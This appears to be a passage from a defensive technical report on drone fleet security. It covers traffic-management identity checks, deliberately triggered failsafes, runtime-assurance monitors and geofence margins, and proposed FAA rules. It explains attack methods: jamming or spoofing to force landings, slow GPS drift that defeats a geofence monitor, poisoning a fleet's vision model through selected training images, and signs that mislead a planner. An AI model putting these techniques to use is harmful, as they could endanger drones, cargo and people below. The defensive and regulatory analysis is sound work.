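| Unclear roles and permissions | Move from a low-level account to flight control and data management |
| Unencrypted or outdated 4G and 5G links | Intercept detailed aerial images and flight paths |
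| Malicious code planted through suppliers | Use flight controllers, docking-station communications equipment or ground software to send data abroad |

The right-hand column describes what attackers could do. In the company's case, the ministry reports only that attackers viewed records. It does not say that anyone sent a command, changed a route or took control of a drone, or that investigators found planted code. It also attributes several of the weaknesses to "some" platforms, so it is unclear which weaknesses this company had.

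Viewing records can still help someone plan a later attack. Flight logs show where and when drones fly low, which would help an attacker choose where to put a jammer or a printed sign. An equipment list that includes software versions also shows which aircraft still lack a software fix.

### Docking stations and software downloads

A docking station often stands unattended, and every drone that lands there depends on it. An intruder who opens the housing may find the station's login credentials for the platform. If all the stations share one set, the intruder can impersonate any of them. If each station has its own, the operator can block the compromised station and keep the others working. The platform should also let each station report only on itself and the drones inside it.

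False reports from a docking station could affect flights. For example, if the station reports that a half-empty battery is full, the platform may launch a drone that cannot get home. The drone can catch this by measuring its own battery before take-off.

A data cable between the station and the drone creates another risk, because message signing often does not cover USB connections. A compromised station could therefore bypass the radio link's protection. Charging contacts that carry only power avoid this, but logs and updates then have to travel wirelessly, which may be slower. There is little public evidence of real attacks on docking stations. The ministry says code could be hidden in their communications equipment but describes no example.

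An attacker can reach several fleets at once through a manufacturer's download site. On 24 July 2026, someone took control of the internet domain settings of CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). These settings determine which server visitors reach, so the attacker could redirect them. The attacker also obtained security certificates for all of the company's subdomains, which would have made connections to a false site look secure.

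CubePilot regained control the same day, had the certificates revoked and told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had checked the files. SC Media's 29 July article does not report that anyone had altered the firmware. A drone that checks the manufacturer's signature would reject an altered file.

Weather, terrain and obstacle data need similar protection. Sharifi and colleagues warn that many drone systems assume any encrypted web address is safe, and recommend that data providers sign and timestamp their files. The timestamp matters because an old map can have a valid signature but leave out a crane that went up yesterday.

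### How traffic services exchange flight plans

UTM has no central control tower. Each operator runs or hires a traffic service, and the services coordinate through a shared directory. When the medicine fleet plans a delivery, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The fleet's service describes the flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It asks the directory which other services have flights nearby.
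3. It compares its plan with theirs and looks for overlaps.
4. If it finds none, it files the plan with codes showing that it checked the latest versions of the others.
5. If another plan has arrived in the meantime, the directory rejects the filing and the service has to check again.

Two delivery companies, Flytrex and Wing, already coordinate this way near Dallas. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a Flytrex press release published by sUAS News, claims that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026 without a conflict. This suggests that the system works between cooperating companies, but the release does not mention any test against an attacker.

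The services prove their identities with OAuth 2.0. An authorization server checks who a service is and issues a signed token that states what the service may do, which systems should accept the token and when it expires. *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (Miranda, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) recommends tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, so that a thief has little time to use one. It also recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. The authorization server can tie a token to the certificate of the service that requested it, which makes a stolen token useless without the matching private key.

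The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) states that 99 percent of the messages that needed a digital signature had one, and that fewer than 0.1 percent of the signed messages failed the check. The participants supplied these figures themselves, after fixing most of the early problems. The FAA considered having a participant send messages with bad signatures or tokens to see whether the others would accept them, but left this out of the test. The test therefore shows that honest services can sign messages reliably, but not that they reject forgeries.

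Miranda and colleagues examined a test network built with InterUSS, the open-source project behind a widely used directory. They found unprotected connections between database servers, a faulty authorization process and an exposed private key. The project makes this test setup insecure on purpose, so the findings do not show that working networks have the same faults, but copying the test settings into a live system could introduce them. Anyone who obtained the key that signs tokens could impersonate every service in the network.

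### False plans and false closures

A valid token shows which service filed a flight plan, but not whether a drone will fly it. An intruder with one service's credentials could reserve airspace for flights that never happen. The directory is first-come, first-served, so a false one-hour plan covering the airspace above the medicine depot could keep all 200 drones on the ground. Limiting the size and duration of plans would reduce the damage. Regulators could also look for services that often reserve airspace without using it, although an honest operator may cancel many flights in bad weather.

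A false airspace closure would be more disruptive because it can affect flights that already have approval. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated a single genuine closure that meant 40 planned flights needed new routes. When new plans for all 40 were submitted within 30 seconds, the slower conflict checks took almost 30 seconds. Another drone, already in the air, had strayed from its plan and had 60 seconds to get a new one approved before declaring an emergency, and the conflict check alone could take nearly half of that time.

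The delay grows because each approval can make the other checks out of date. In an extreme case, 40 services start and finish checking plans for the same airspace at the same time. The directory accepts one plan, and the other 39 services start again. The simulation allowed five attempts per flight, so only five plans would be accepted and 35 would fail, even if none of the routes overlapped. Real submissions would be less synchronised. A queue or a priority lane for airborne drones would avoid the problem.

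The service with the fastest connection also has an advantage in this race. In Jessen's simulation, slowing one service's link to the directory made the directory more likely to accept a competing flight from the other service. An attacker who flooded one company's connection with traffic could therefore make that company lose airspace without sending any false data.

Human review protects better against false closures but is slower. At one site in the FAA's field test, 95 percent of warnings about conflicts with closed airspace reached the operator within 53 seconds, and the slowest took 365 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 795 metres in 53 seconds. A sensible compromise is for drones to avoid the closed area immediately while a supervisor contacts the authority that supposedly issued the closure. A false closure would still delay deliveries until someone cancelled it.

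### False tracks and outages

A false position broadcast can lead drones to fly too close to another aircraft. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* simulated up to 16 delivery drones in one square kilometre with another drone that broadcast a false position. When all 16 used the broadcast position, they came within 50 metres of that drone an average of 2.2 times in a two-minute run. The average fell to 0.23 when they estimated its position from signal strength instead. Close encounters among the delivery drones averaged 6.8 in both cases, so encounters with the spoofing drone made up about a quarter of the total when the drones used its broadcast position.

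The method works poorly in sparse traffic. With only four delivery drones measuring the signal, the typical position error was more than 300 metres. The simulation also flagged the broadcast to the drones as false after five seconds, so it did not test how quickly they would have detected this themselves.

An outage can stop flights even when no data is false. On 13 November 2026, a communications failure affected all 22 US control centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop* (Stan, 2026) reports that investigators were considering a software update as the cause. Officials had seen no sign of a cyberattack and had not announced a cause. The failure involved crewed aviation, but it shows how many flights can depend on one communications system.

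If drone traffic management failed in the same way, new deliveries would have to wait. Drones in the air could follow their approved plans but would not learn about new closures or changes to other flights. Landing them immediately would keep them from relying on old information but might put them down in unsuitable places.

The directory can keep copies of its database on several servers so that it survives the loss of one. A typical design needs a majority of the servers to be running, so a directory with five servers keeps working if two fail. Copies do not protect against a false flight plan or a faulty update, because both can spread to every server.

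### Drones that trust one another

Drones working together may share wind readings, obstacle locations and their own positions. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) describes a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on using one compromised drone to attack other drones or the ground station, because they already trust it. Control-room software should therefore check data from the fleet's own drones as carefully as data from an unknown source.

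Signatures let drones reject messages from outsiders, but a compromised drone has a valid key. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes how such a drone could report false conditions and make others change course. The survey recommends comparing reports from several drones, which works only if enough uncompromised drones are nearby.

The way the software combines reports also matters. Suppose ten drones measure the wind and the fleet stops flying when the result exceeds 8 metres a second. Nine drones report 5, but a compromised one reports 45:

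average = (9 × 5 + 45) / 10 = 9

The single false report grounds the group. If the software used the median (the middle value), the result would be 5, even with up to four false reports out of ten. But a real gust measured by only one or two drones would also have no effect.

A drone's report cannot be compared with others when only that drone has seen something, such as a new crane. As with signs, other drones can be more cautious because of the report, but they should not skip their own checks because it says "all clear". Agreement between drones is also weaker evidence if they all use the same vision model, since they may make the same mistakes.

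### Models retrained on fleet data

A fleet operator can improve its drones' vision model by collecting images from daily flights, labelling them, retraining the model and sending the new version to every drone. An attacker may then be able to influence the model without breaking into the company, by planting misleading examples in the training data (data poisoning). *Collaborative Air-Ground Sensing, Communication, Computing, Storage, and Intelligence for Low-Altitude Economy* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists data poisoning among the threats to systems that combine drones with computers on the ground.

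Selecting unusual images for training can make poisoning easier. Suppose the fleet collects 100,000 images a week, and engineers label only the 2,000 that are hardest for the model. An attacker leaves a strange object beside a busy landing site, and it appears in 200 images, all of which are among the 2,000 labeled. The object is in 0.2 percent of the week's images but 10 percent of the new training examples. If the ground around it is always clear, the model may learn to associate the object with a safe landing place, even though every label is correct. The attacker could later put the same object somewhere dangerous to land.

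In federated learning, each drone or local server trains its own copy of the model and shares only the changes, which keeps the images private. The central server then averages the changes, and one participant can have a large effect on the result. Suppose 199 drones propose raising one of the model's internal numbers by 0.01, and a compromised drone proposes lowering it by 3.99:

average change = (199 × 0.01 − 3.99) / 200 = −0.01

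The compromised drone has reversed the change that all the others proposed. If the server limits each proposal to 0.02 in either direction, the average is 0.00985, almost exactly what the honest drones proposed. The limit also weakens useful proposals from a drone that has operated in rare conditions, such as the only one to have flown in snow.

The operator can limit how many training images come from one place and record which drone and account supplied each image. Engineers can then remove suspicious images and retrain the model. They should also keep a test set that the fleet cannot change, although testing on it can miss a backdoor.

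### Independent faults and common-mode failures

A poisoned model or a bad platform update can cause a common-mode failure. To compare that with scattered faults, suppose each of the 200 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of service on any given day. The expected loss is:

200 × 0.001 = 0.2 drones a day

This is the same whether each drone fails independently or one shared cause grounds them all.

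| | Independent faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | 0.2 drones | 0.2 drones |
| Chance of a day with no losses | 82% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing three or more drones in a day | About 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 200 in a day | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one total shutdown in a year | Practically zero | 31% |

If drones fail independently, two spares are enough on all but about one day in 900. If the failures share a cause, spares with the same software do not help. The operator has a 69 percent chance of going a year without seeing a shared failure, so a long record without a shutdown is weak evidence that the fleet is safe from one.

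These figures are based on the shared cause occurring by accident. An attacker can choose when to trigger it and might pick a day when hospitals most need deliveries.

### What the defences cost

Access control is the cheapest security measure to start with. The Ministry of State Security recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and automatic blocking of logins from unusual addresses or at unusual hours. It also advises companies to require approval for route changes and bulk downloads. These measures could limit what an intruder does with a stolen account, but they slow down staff, and an automatic block might lock out a supervisor who is travelling during an emergency.

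Limiting the speed of fleet-wide changes gives staff time to notice an intruder. If the platform can change the routes of only ten drones a minute, rerouting a fleet of 200 takes 20 minutes. That is too slow for an emergency stop, so emergency stops must be exempt from the limit, and an intruder could use this exemption to halt the fleet. Requiring two people to approve a full stop reduces this risk, provided that two people are always on duty.

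Many operators may rent space on the same platform. The cheapest arrangement keeps all the customers' records in one database and relies on the software to show each company only its own. One missing check could expose every customer's records. Giving each customer a separate database and encryption key limits the damage, and separate servers limit it further, but each step adds equipment and maintenance. The platform provider's own administrators may still have access to every customer's data, so their accounts need the strictest protection.

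Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. Suppose an update causes a fault on 1 percent of flights, and the operator first installs it on ten drones that each make ten flights a day. The chance of seeing the fault is:

after one day: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

after three days: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

The other 190 drones keep flying with the old software and any security flaw the update repairs. An operator might therefore shorten the trial for an urgent repair and accept a greater risk of an ordinary fault. Maps, settings and vision models need staged releases too, because a fault in any of them can ground a fleet. A trial is unlikely to reveal malicious code that waits for a certain date or a hidden signal.

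Software diversity is the most expensive of these defences. Suppose half of a 200-drone fleet uses one autopilot and half another, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 daily chance of complete failure. Compared with using a single autopilot with the same failure rate, the daily chance of losing all 200 drones falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but the chance of losing at least 100 almost doubles, to about 1 in 500. The operator also has to test and update two systems and train staff on both.

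The two halves of the fleet would not be fully independent. PX4 and ArduPilot both use MAVLink, for example, and the halves might also share a fleet platform, a traffic service and satellite signals. For a fleet of 200, a second autopilot is probably worth less than staged updates and tighter access control, unless the deliveries are so important that half the fleet must keep flying.

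## Failsafes and limits that hold when another layer is compromised

When a link or sensor fails in flight, a drone uses failsafes, which are preset responses such as hovering or landing. Some aircraft also have a simple monitor that can override the software flying the aircraft. Most failsafes were designed for accidental failures, and an attacker who knows what triggers them can sometimes use them against the drone.

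### The usual failsafes

A drone without failsafes can be easy to bring down. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), researchers disrupted the link to a Crazyflie, a tiny research drone with no safe mode, and it crashed during autonomous flight. Commercial drones normally have several ways to respond to a disrupted link.

| Response | Typical trigger | What an attacker gains by causing it |
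|---|---|---|
| Hover | Loss of the command link | A stationary target with a draining battery |
| Return | Longer loss of the link, or a low battery | A cancelled delivery and a predictable route |
| Land | Very low battery, or loss of satellite positioning | A drone and parcel on the ground nearby |
| Divert | Home is out of reach or unsafe | Influence over which landing site the drone uses |
| Cut power and release a parachute | Loss of control, or crossing an outer boundary | A drone that comes down wherever the wind takes it |

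According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most of the autopilot's failsafes begin with a short hover, which gives the operator time to override them. If several faults occur together, PX4 uses the most severe of their configured responses. An autonomous multicopter that loses its position first tries to return, then to land, and finally descends if it has no position estimate. ArduPilot's optional advanced failsafe system treats three seconds without a satellite fix as a GPS failure, according to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*.

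A failsafe can also be missing without anyone noticing. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get back. If PX4 has no estimate of the remaining time, for example because nobody entered the battery's capacity, this failsafe never triggers and gives no warning. Only the simpler alarm at a fixed battery level remains.

### Triggering a failsafe on purpose

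*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes fault handling as an attack surface. If a drone hovers when it loses its link, someone with a jammer can hold it in place and then capture or destroy it. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) adds that a thief could cut the link, wait for the drone to land, and take the parcel or the whole aircraft.

An attacker who knows a drone's failsafe settings can choose which response to trigger. Suppose the medicine drone returns home when it loses its link and lands when it loses satellite positioning. An attacker can cancel the delivery by jamming the link, or force the drone to land by jamming both the link and satellite positioning. The attacker can also influence where it lands by choosing when to start jamming.

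PX4 has an optional check on satellite receivers that can make the drone return or land if it detects a fault. The drone hovers first, and PX4 resumes the mission if the fault clears during that time. Once the return or landing has begun, it continues even if the signals recover. With a five-second hover, an attacker could therefore end a delivery by jamming the signals for just over five seconds.

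Spoofing can be worse than jamming because the position estimate may still look valid. According to Sharifi and colleagues, the geofence and return-to-home function on most small drones depend on GPS alone, so one false position can defeat both. If the estimate is 200 metres too far east, a drone returning home will try to land 200 metres west of its home point.

A response that suits one drone may also be wrong for a fleet. If a mobile network outage sends 60 drones back to a depot that can land two a minute, the last drone has to wait 30 minutes, longer than a whole delivery flight. *ADR 0136 containment*, a design note from the delivery company DroneUp, instead lets a drone in trouble divert to a landing zone the company has already judged safe. Spreading drones across several such zones avoids the queue and makes their destinations harder to predict.

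*SoK - Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (2019) suggests another option for a drone that has lost both its link and its satellite positioning. It could record its manoeuvres and reverse them to get home. Wind makes this unreliable, because reversing a manoeuvre does not reverse the wind:

error = 2 × wind speed × outbound flight time

In a steady wind of 2 metres a second, a drone that reverses a five-minute outbound flight would miss its starting point by 1,200 metres. Reversing the outbound flight is more plausible for very short flights or for a drone that can measure its movement over the ground.

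### How runtime assurance works

Failsafes usually wait for a fault. Runtime assurance places a simple trusted monitor between a complex controller and the aircraft, and overrides the controller when a safety limit is near. The main standard for drones is F3269-21, published by the standards organisation ASTM as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). For a delivery drone with a learned planner, its design would work like this:

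1. The planner proposes a path.
2. An input manager checks the incoming data for impossible values and for disagreement between sources.
3. A safety monitor checks whether the drone's behaviour is approaching a fixed limit.
4. If it is, a switch disconnects the planner and connects a trusted fallback, such as braking to a hover.
5. The monitor may return control to the planner once its proposals are acceptable again.

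The fallback can be much less capable than the planner because it only has to keep the drone safe, not deliver the parcel. This narrower job also makes it easier to test thoroughly. The idea, known as the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s.

Runtime assurance protects the drone only in conditions that the monitor can recognise and the fallback can handle:

protected conditions = conditions the monitor covers ∩ conditions the fallback covers

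If a drone's monitor can detect a crowd below but its only fallback is to land immediately, flight over crowds is outside the system's protected conditions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that the designer must then add a suitable fallback or rule out flight over crowds.

The standard also requires designers to account for every delay between a sensor reading and a completed recovery. It recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures to prevent rapid switching between the planner and the fallback. A monitor that takes over too readily would let an attacker stop deliveries by causing sensor readings that look dangerous but are harmless.

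### What tests have shown

The strongest flight results come from a crewed jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Its safety filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, which is smoother than switching between them. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the aircraft's limits. This is good evidence that such a filter can withstand bad commands, but the tests did not cover false sensor readings.

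The evidence for drones is thinner. In simulations for *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), an aircraft abandoned an unsafe landing and flew into open space. The researchers gave the aircraft a perfect monitor, so the result is evidence that the planned escape works, but not that a monitor would detect the fault. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports a real test flight from a project with the air-taxi company Volocopter, but the monitor only sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station.

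Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a German feasibility study of a cargo drone that would end its flight if it crossed a geofence. The aim was to keep it away from populated areas. Deliberately crashing in an empty field may be safer than flying on towards a town, but an attacker who could fake the boundary crossing could cause that crash.

### A geofence needs room to stop

Suppose the medicine drone is flying straight towards a no-fly zone at 15 metres a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and half a second passes before braking begins. The distance it needs is:

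stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

The monitor therefore has to act at least 30 metres before the boundary. PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed the boundary, so this drone would stop 30 metres inside the no-fly zone. The development version of PX4 adds a second boundary inside the first, but this second boundary is off by default. Its guide recommends a margin of at least speed² / (2 × braking deceleration), or 22.5 metres here, plus extra for effects such as wind and position errors.

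Small changes in the assumed delay or speed make a large difference to the stopping distance. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) measured a delay of 1.033 seconds in a low-cost geofence system, almost all of it because the GPS module updated only once a second. That delay would raise the stopping distance to about 38 metres. If a tailwind increased the drone's ground speed to 20 metres a second, the drone would need 50 metres to stop even with the original half-second delay.

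### Why the monitor needs its own inputs

Now suppose a spoofer has slowly shifted the drone's estimated position 20 metres farther from the no-fly zone. The monitor uses the same estimate as the planner, so when it calculates that the boundary is 30 metres away, the true distance is 10 metres. The drone brakes as designed but stops 20 metres inside the zone.

A false GPS reading can defeat a geofence monitor even if the monitor's code is short, well tested and mathematically proved correct. PX4 lets operators choose whether the geofence uses the combined position estimate or the GPS reading directly. Using the GPS reading directly protects against some faults in the estimator, but not against a false reading.

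A second satellite receiver does not necessarily protect a drone from spoofing. The PX4 autopilot can compare two receivers and flag a horizontal disagreement of more than 5 metres, but by default it only issues a warning. The comparison also cannot detect a spoofer that shifts both reported positions equally.

A monitor could instead use a downward camera that recognises surveyed landmarks, and brake when either the camera or the satellite receiver places the drone too close to the boundary. The attacker would then have to falsify both position readings. The drone would also stop unnecessarily more often. If the camera's error can reach 4 metres, the margin should grow from 30 to 34 metres.

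In simulations by Park and Yoo, a monitor based on the drone's own position filter caught only one in ten attacks that shifted the position by half a centimetre a second, but all ten at 1 centimetre a second. A detector with an independent position reference caught every attack at both speeds. This advantage is limited, though, because half a centimetre a second adds up to only 3 metres in ten minutes, which a sensible geofence margin could absorb.

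Two Amazon drones crashed in Oregon on 16 December 2024 after faulty lidar readings led their software to conclude that they had landed, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The software cut the motors at 217 feet (66 metres) on one drone and, four minutes later, at 183 feet (56 metres) on the other. The previous model also had two metal prongs that detected contact with the ground, and it registered a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed, so a lidar error alone could not have caused it to register one.

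Amazon disputes that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes, and says it now uses several inputs to rule out this kind of accident. Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the US accident investigator's final report found no rain in the area. A copy of the investigator's record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Nobody attacked these drones, but an attacker who could falsify the altitude reading might have caused the same crashes.

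### One attack across several layers

An attack can move through a drone's layers even if each one responds correctly to the information it receives. In a hypothetical case, a thief hangs a printed banner beside the route of a drone carrying medicine, then waits in a car park just inside a no-fly zone. If the banner misleads the drone into entering the zone, its geofence failsafe, which is set to land, could bring it down near the thief.

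| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The banner makes the camera model report an obstacle across the route | A rangefinder that finds the route clear |
| Planning | The planner chooses a detour through the no-fly zone | Ordinary software that checks the plan against the approved area |
| Flight | The drone approaches the boundary | A monitor that brakes 30 metres before it, using an independent position |
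| Failsafe | The drone crosses the boundary and lands | A rule that sends it to a pre-approved landing site instead |
| Recovery | The thief takes the parcel | A supervisor who notices in time and sends the drone elsewhere |

The planning check has to cover more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime filters mostly check immediate safety, such as whether a vehicle will hit something. A collision filter would approve the detour in this example if it were free of obstacles. A mission-level check would also test whether the detour avoids restricted areas and leaves enough battery to finish the mission.

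Braking at the boundary does not end the attack if the banner is still in view. Once the monitor returns control, the planner may propose the same detour again, and the drone could alternate between detouring and braking until its battery runs low and it lands. A limit on repeated takeovers would prevent this. For example, after the second takeover, the drone could ignore the planner and fly home along its original route.

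If four barriers each miss one attack in five and their failures are independent, only one attack in 625 gets past them all. If all four depend on the same camera, the figure could be close to one in five. An operator should trace where each barrier gets its data before counting it as a separate layer.

### What a remote supervisor can do

A supervisor typically sees the drone's reported position, flight mode and battery level, and perhaps live video. If the drone has accepted a false position, a supervisor who recognises the place in the video may notice the mistake. The reported flight mode can also be wrong, as in the PX4 flaw that displays "Hold" while the drone flies on.

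A supervisor's response time depends on workload and on how clearly the software presents the problem. Suppose an alarm takes 1 second to arrive, and the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice it, 10 to understand it and 2 to send a command. In those 18 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 270 metres, nine times the geofence's stopping distance. Emergency braking therefore has to be automatic. Supervisors are more useful once the drone has stopped, when they have time to compare the video with a map or call the customer.

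A longer hover gives the supervisor more time but also keeps the drone where the attacker wants it. With a five-second hover, the supervisor would be too late to stop the drone from starting its next response. A reasonable compromise is to hover longer over a closed depot than over a public street.

Some manual interventions are dangerous. PX4's kill switch stops the motors immediately, and they restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 60 metres hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, before that window closes. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, a ground station or companion computer can also order the drone to end its flight. An attacker who compromises either one might be able to do the same.

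Human control also needs limits, because someone who steals a supervisor's account can take over a drone as easily as the supervisor can. In PX4's new two-boundary design, the outer geofence still applies after a person takes control. Similarly, a drone could accept an order to land at an approved site but refuse an order to switch off its monitor in flight. This might occasionally obstruct a supervisor who has a good reason to switch it off, such as when the monitor is faulty.

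ASTM's standard allows a person to be the fallback but requires the fallback to be available when the monitor selects it. A remote supervisor cannot meet that requirement while someone is jamming the link. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safer arrangement for a crewed aircraft, in which an automatic fallback acts first and the pilot is a second backup. For a drone flying beyond visual line of sight, the automatic fallback also has to work without the supervisor.

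If an attacker disrupts both the link and satellite positioning, the supervisor cannot take over and the drone cannot reliably return home. The drone then needs a way to land that depends on neither, such as using its camera to find clear ground and a rangefinder to measure its height. An attacker could still place a misleading pattern on the ground, but would have to predict where the drone would land.

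## What aviation and product law requires

Many of the defences described so far cost money, add weight or reduce flying time, so whether a fleet has them depends partly on the law. Rules in the United States, the European Union and China require companies to protect drones and their networks from intruders, or will soon. None of them clearly requires anyone to show that a drone's vision model or planner can withstand deliberate deception.

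### The proposed US rule

The FAA currently approves most commercial flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) case by case, through waivers and exemptions. Two proposed parts of the aviation regulations would replace this system. Part 108 would cover operators and manufacturers, and Part 146 would cover automated data services, including UAS traffic management (UTM). The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the joint proposal in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 (FAA and TSA, 2025).

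The proposal is not yet law, and the final text may differ from it. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to issue a final rule, and the agency missed that deadline on 7 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs the next morning, where it had been under review since 10 July. An executive order had set an earlier target, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) put at 2 April.

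Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, permits are for lower-risk work and limit fleet size and aircraft weight, and the agency could issue them quickly. Certificates are for larger or riskier operations and involve a full review, a training programme and a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing hazards). The proposal caps a package-delivery permit at 100 active drones, so the hypothetical fleet of 200 medicine drones would need a certificate.

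Both kinds of operator would have to write a cybersecurity policy and review it at least once a year. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the proposal, lists what the policy must contain:

- ways to protect software, hardware and networks from unauthorised access
- limits on each employee's network access, which must end when the employee leaves
- plans for preparing for cyberattacks, responding to them and reducing their effects

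The proposal sets these goals but leaves the methods to the operator. It does not specifically require multi-factor authentication, separate keys for each drone or signed commands. A small crop-spraying company and a large delivery network can therefore choose different protections, but Crowell & Moring warns that this leaves risky room for interpretation. For example, two operators could both have a policy on unauthorised access when only one has turned on MAVLink message signing.

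### The 96-hour report

Operators would have to report a security incident to the FAA within 96 hours. Reportable incidents would include losing control of a drone, unauthorised access to a drone or its cargo, and unauthorised access to the operator's networks or data, even if no flight is affected. The report would have to describe the incident, the weakness that led to it and what the operator has done about it.

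The 96-hour reporting period starts when the incident happens, not when the operator discovers it. If an intruder logs in to the fleet platform at noon on 1 March and an engineer notices at noon on 10 March, the report was due at noon on 5 March and is already five days late. The FAA might choose not to penalise the operator, but a deadline that nobody could have met gives operators a reason to stay silent about old intrusions.

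Business groups consider the duty too broad. Crenshaw (2025), in *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that operators might have to report every network breach, even those unconnected with drones. The Chamber wants to limit reports to incidents that directly affect the safety or security of drone operations, and to align them with other federal reporting rules. Its objection is reasonable for a retailer whose drone service is a small part of its business. But a narrow definition could miss useful warnings. For example, if an intruder only viewed an operator's flight logs, as in the case China's Ministry of State Security described, the operator could argue that the breach had no direct effect on its operations.

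The FAA may learn of a jamming attack through a different channel, because operators would also report unplanned landings, loss of communication and malfunctions that send a drone into unauthorised airspace. If a jammer forced a drone down, the FAA would learn of the landing, but perhaps not of its cause. Regulators would have to compare reports across operators to notice that several drones had landed near the same place.

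### Data services, manufacturers and right of way

Part 146 would require data service providers to protect their networks, limit staff access, prepare for attacks and measure how well their protections work. They would have to report unscheduled outages as well as intrusions. The FAA suggests that certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, could be one way to comply. An operator could act as its own data service provider.

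The Chamber asks the FAA to confirm that a mobile network carrying a provider's data would not fall under Part 146. That would spare telephone companies a second regulator, but the operator would have to rely on its contract with its mobile provider to address some of the weaknesses that Sonaglio and colleagues demonstrated in 5G networks.

These services may also handle more airspace data in the future. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a plan to restrict drone flights around individual sites, in some cases for up to five years. Most commercial drones could still cross an ordinary restricted area by the quickest practicable route if the operator notified the site. A fleet would need a trustworthy list of those sites and a secure way to notify them.

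Under the FAA's proposal, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the agency accepts and submit the results, instead of getting a traditional airworthiness certificate for each design. For cybersecurity, the FAA expects to accept a standard with requirements similar to those in the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Manufacturers would also have ten days to report any hazard they identify in their drones. The proposal does not define "hazard", but the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents.

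Some of the proposal's safety rules also affect security. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position over ADS-B, but would generally have priority over those that do not. ADS-B messages are not authenticated, so a forged broadcast could make a drone give way to an aircraft that does not exist. To prevent collisions, AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. A drone with that ability could also check whether a reported aircraft was really there. The FAA reopened comments on right of way in January 2026.

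The proposal would also ban manual flight controls, according to the Chamber, which objects on behalf of police and rescue services. A ban would prevent someone who has stolen a supervisor's account from flying the drone by hand, but it would also prevent the supervisor from taking over when the automation goes wrong, which makes the automatic fallback more important.

### What counts as an "unauthorized electronic interaction"

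The manufacturer's main cybersecurity duty, in proposed section 108.875, is to protect the drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The FAA has used this term for airliners for years. Its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a separate proposal for large aeroplanes, defines it as an event, caused by a person, that could affect the aircraft and involves accessing, using, disrupting or modifying information or an aircraft system's interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems but excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming".

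The definition covers a hacker who breaks into a network, but it is much less clear whether it covers an attacker who deceives a sensor without breaking into anything.

| Attack | Reading that includes it | Reading that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite spoofing | False information enters through the receiver, which is an aircraft interface | The attacker transmits radio signals, as a jammer does |
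| Patterned umbrella | The camera is an interface, and the pattern corrupts the information it supplies | An umbrella is a physical object with nothing electronic about it |
| Deceptive sign | The words act as an unauthorised command to the planner | Anyone can put up a sign, and the camera reads it correctly |

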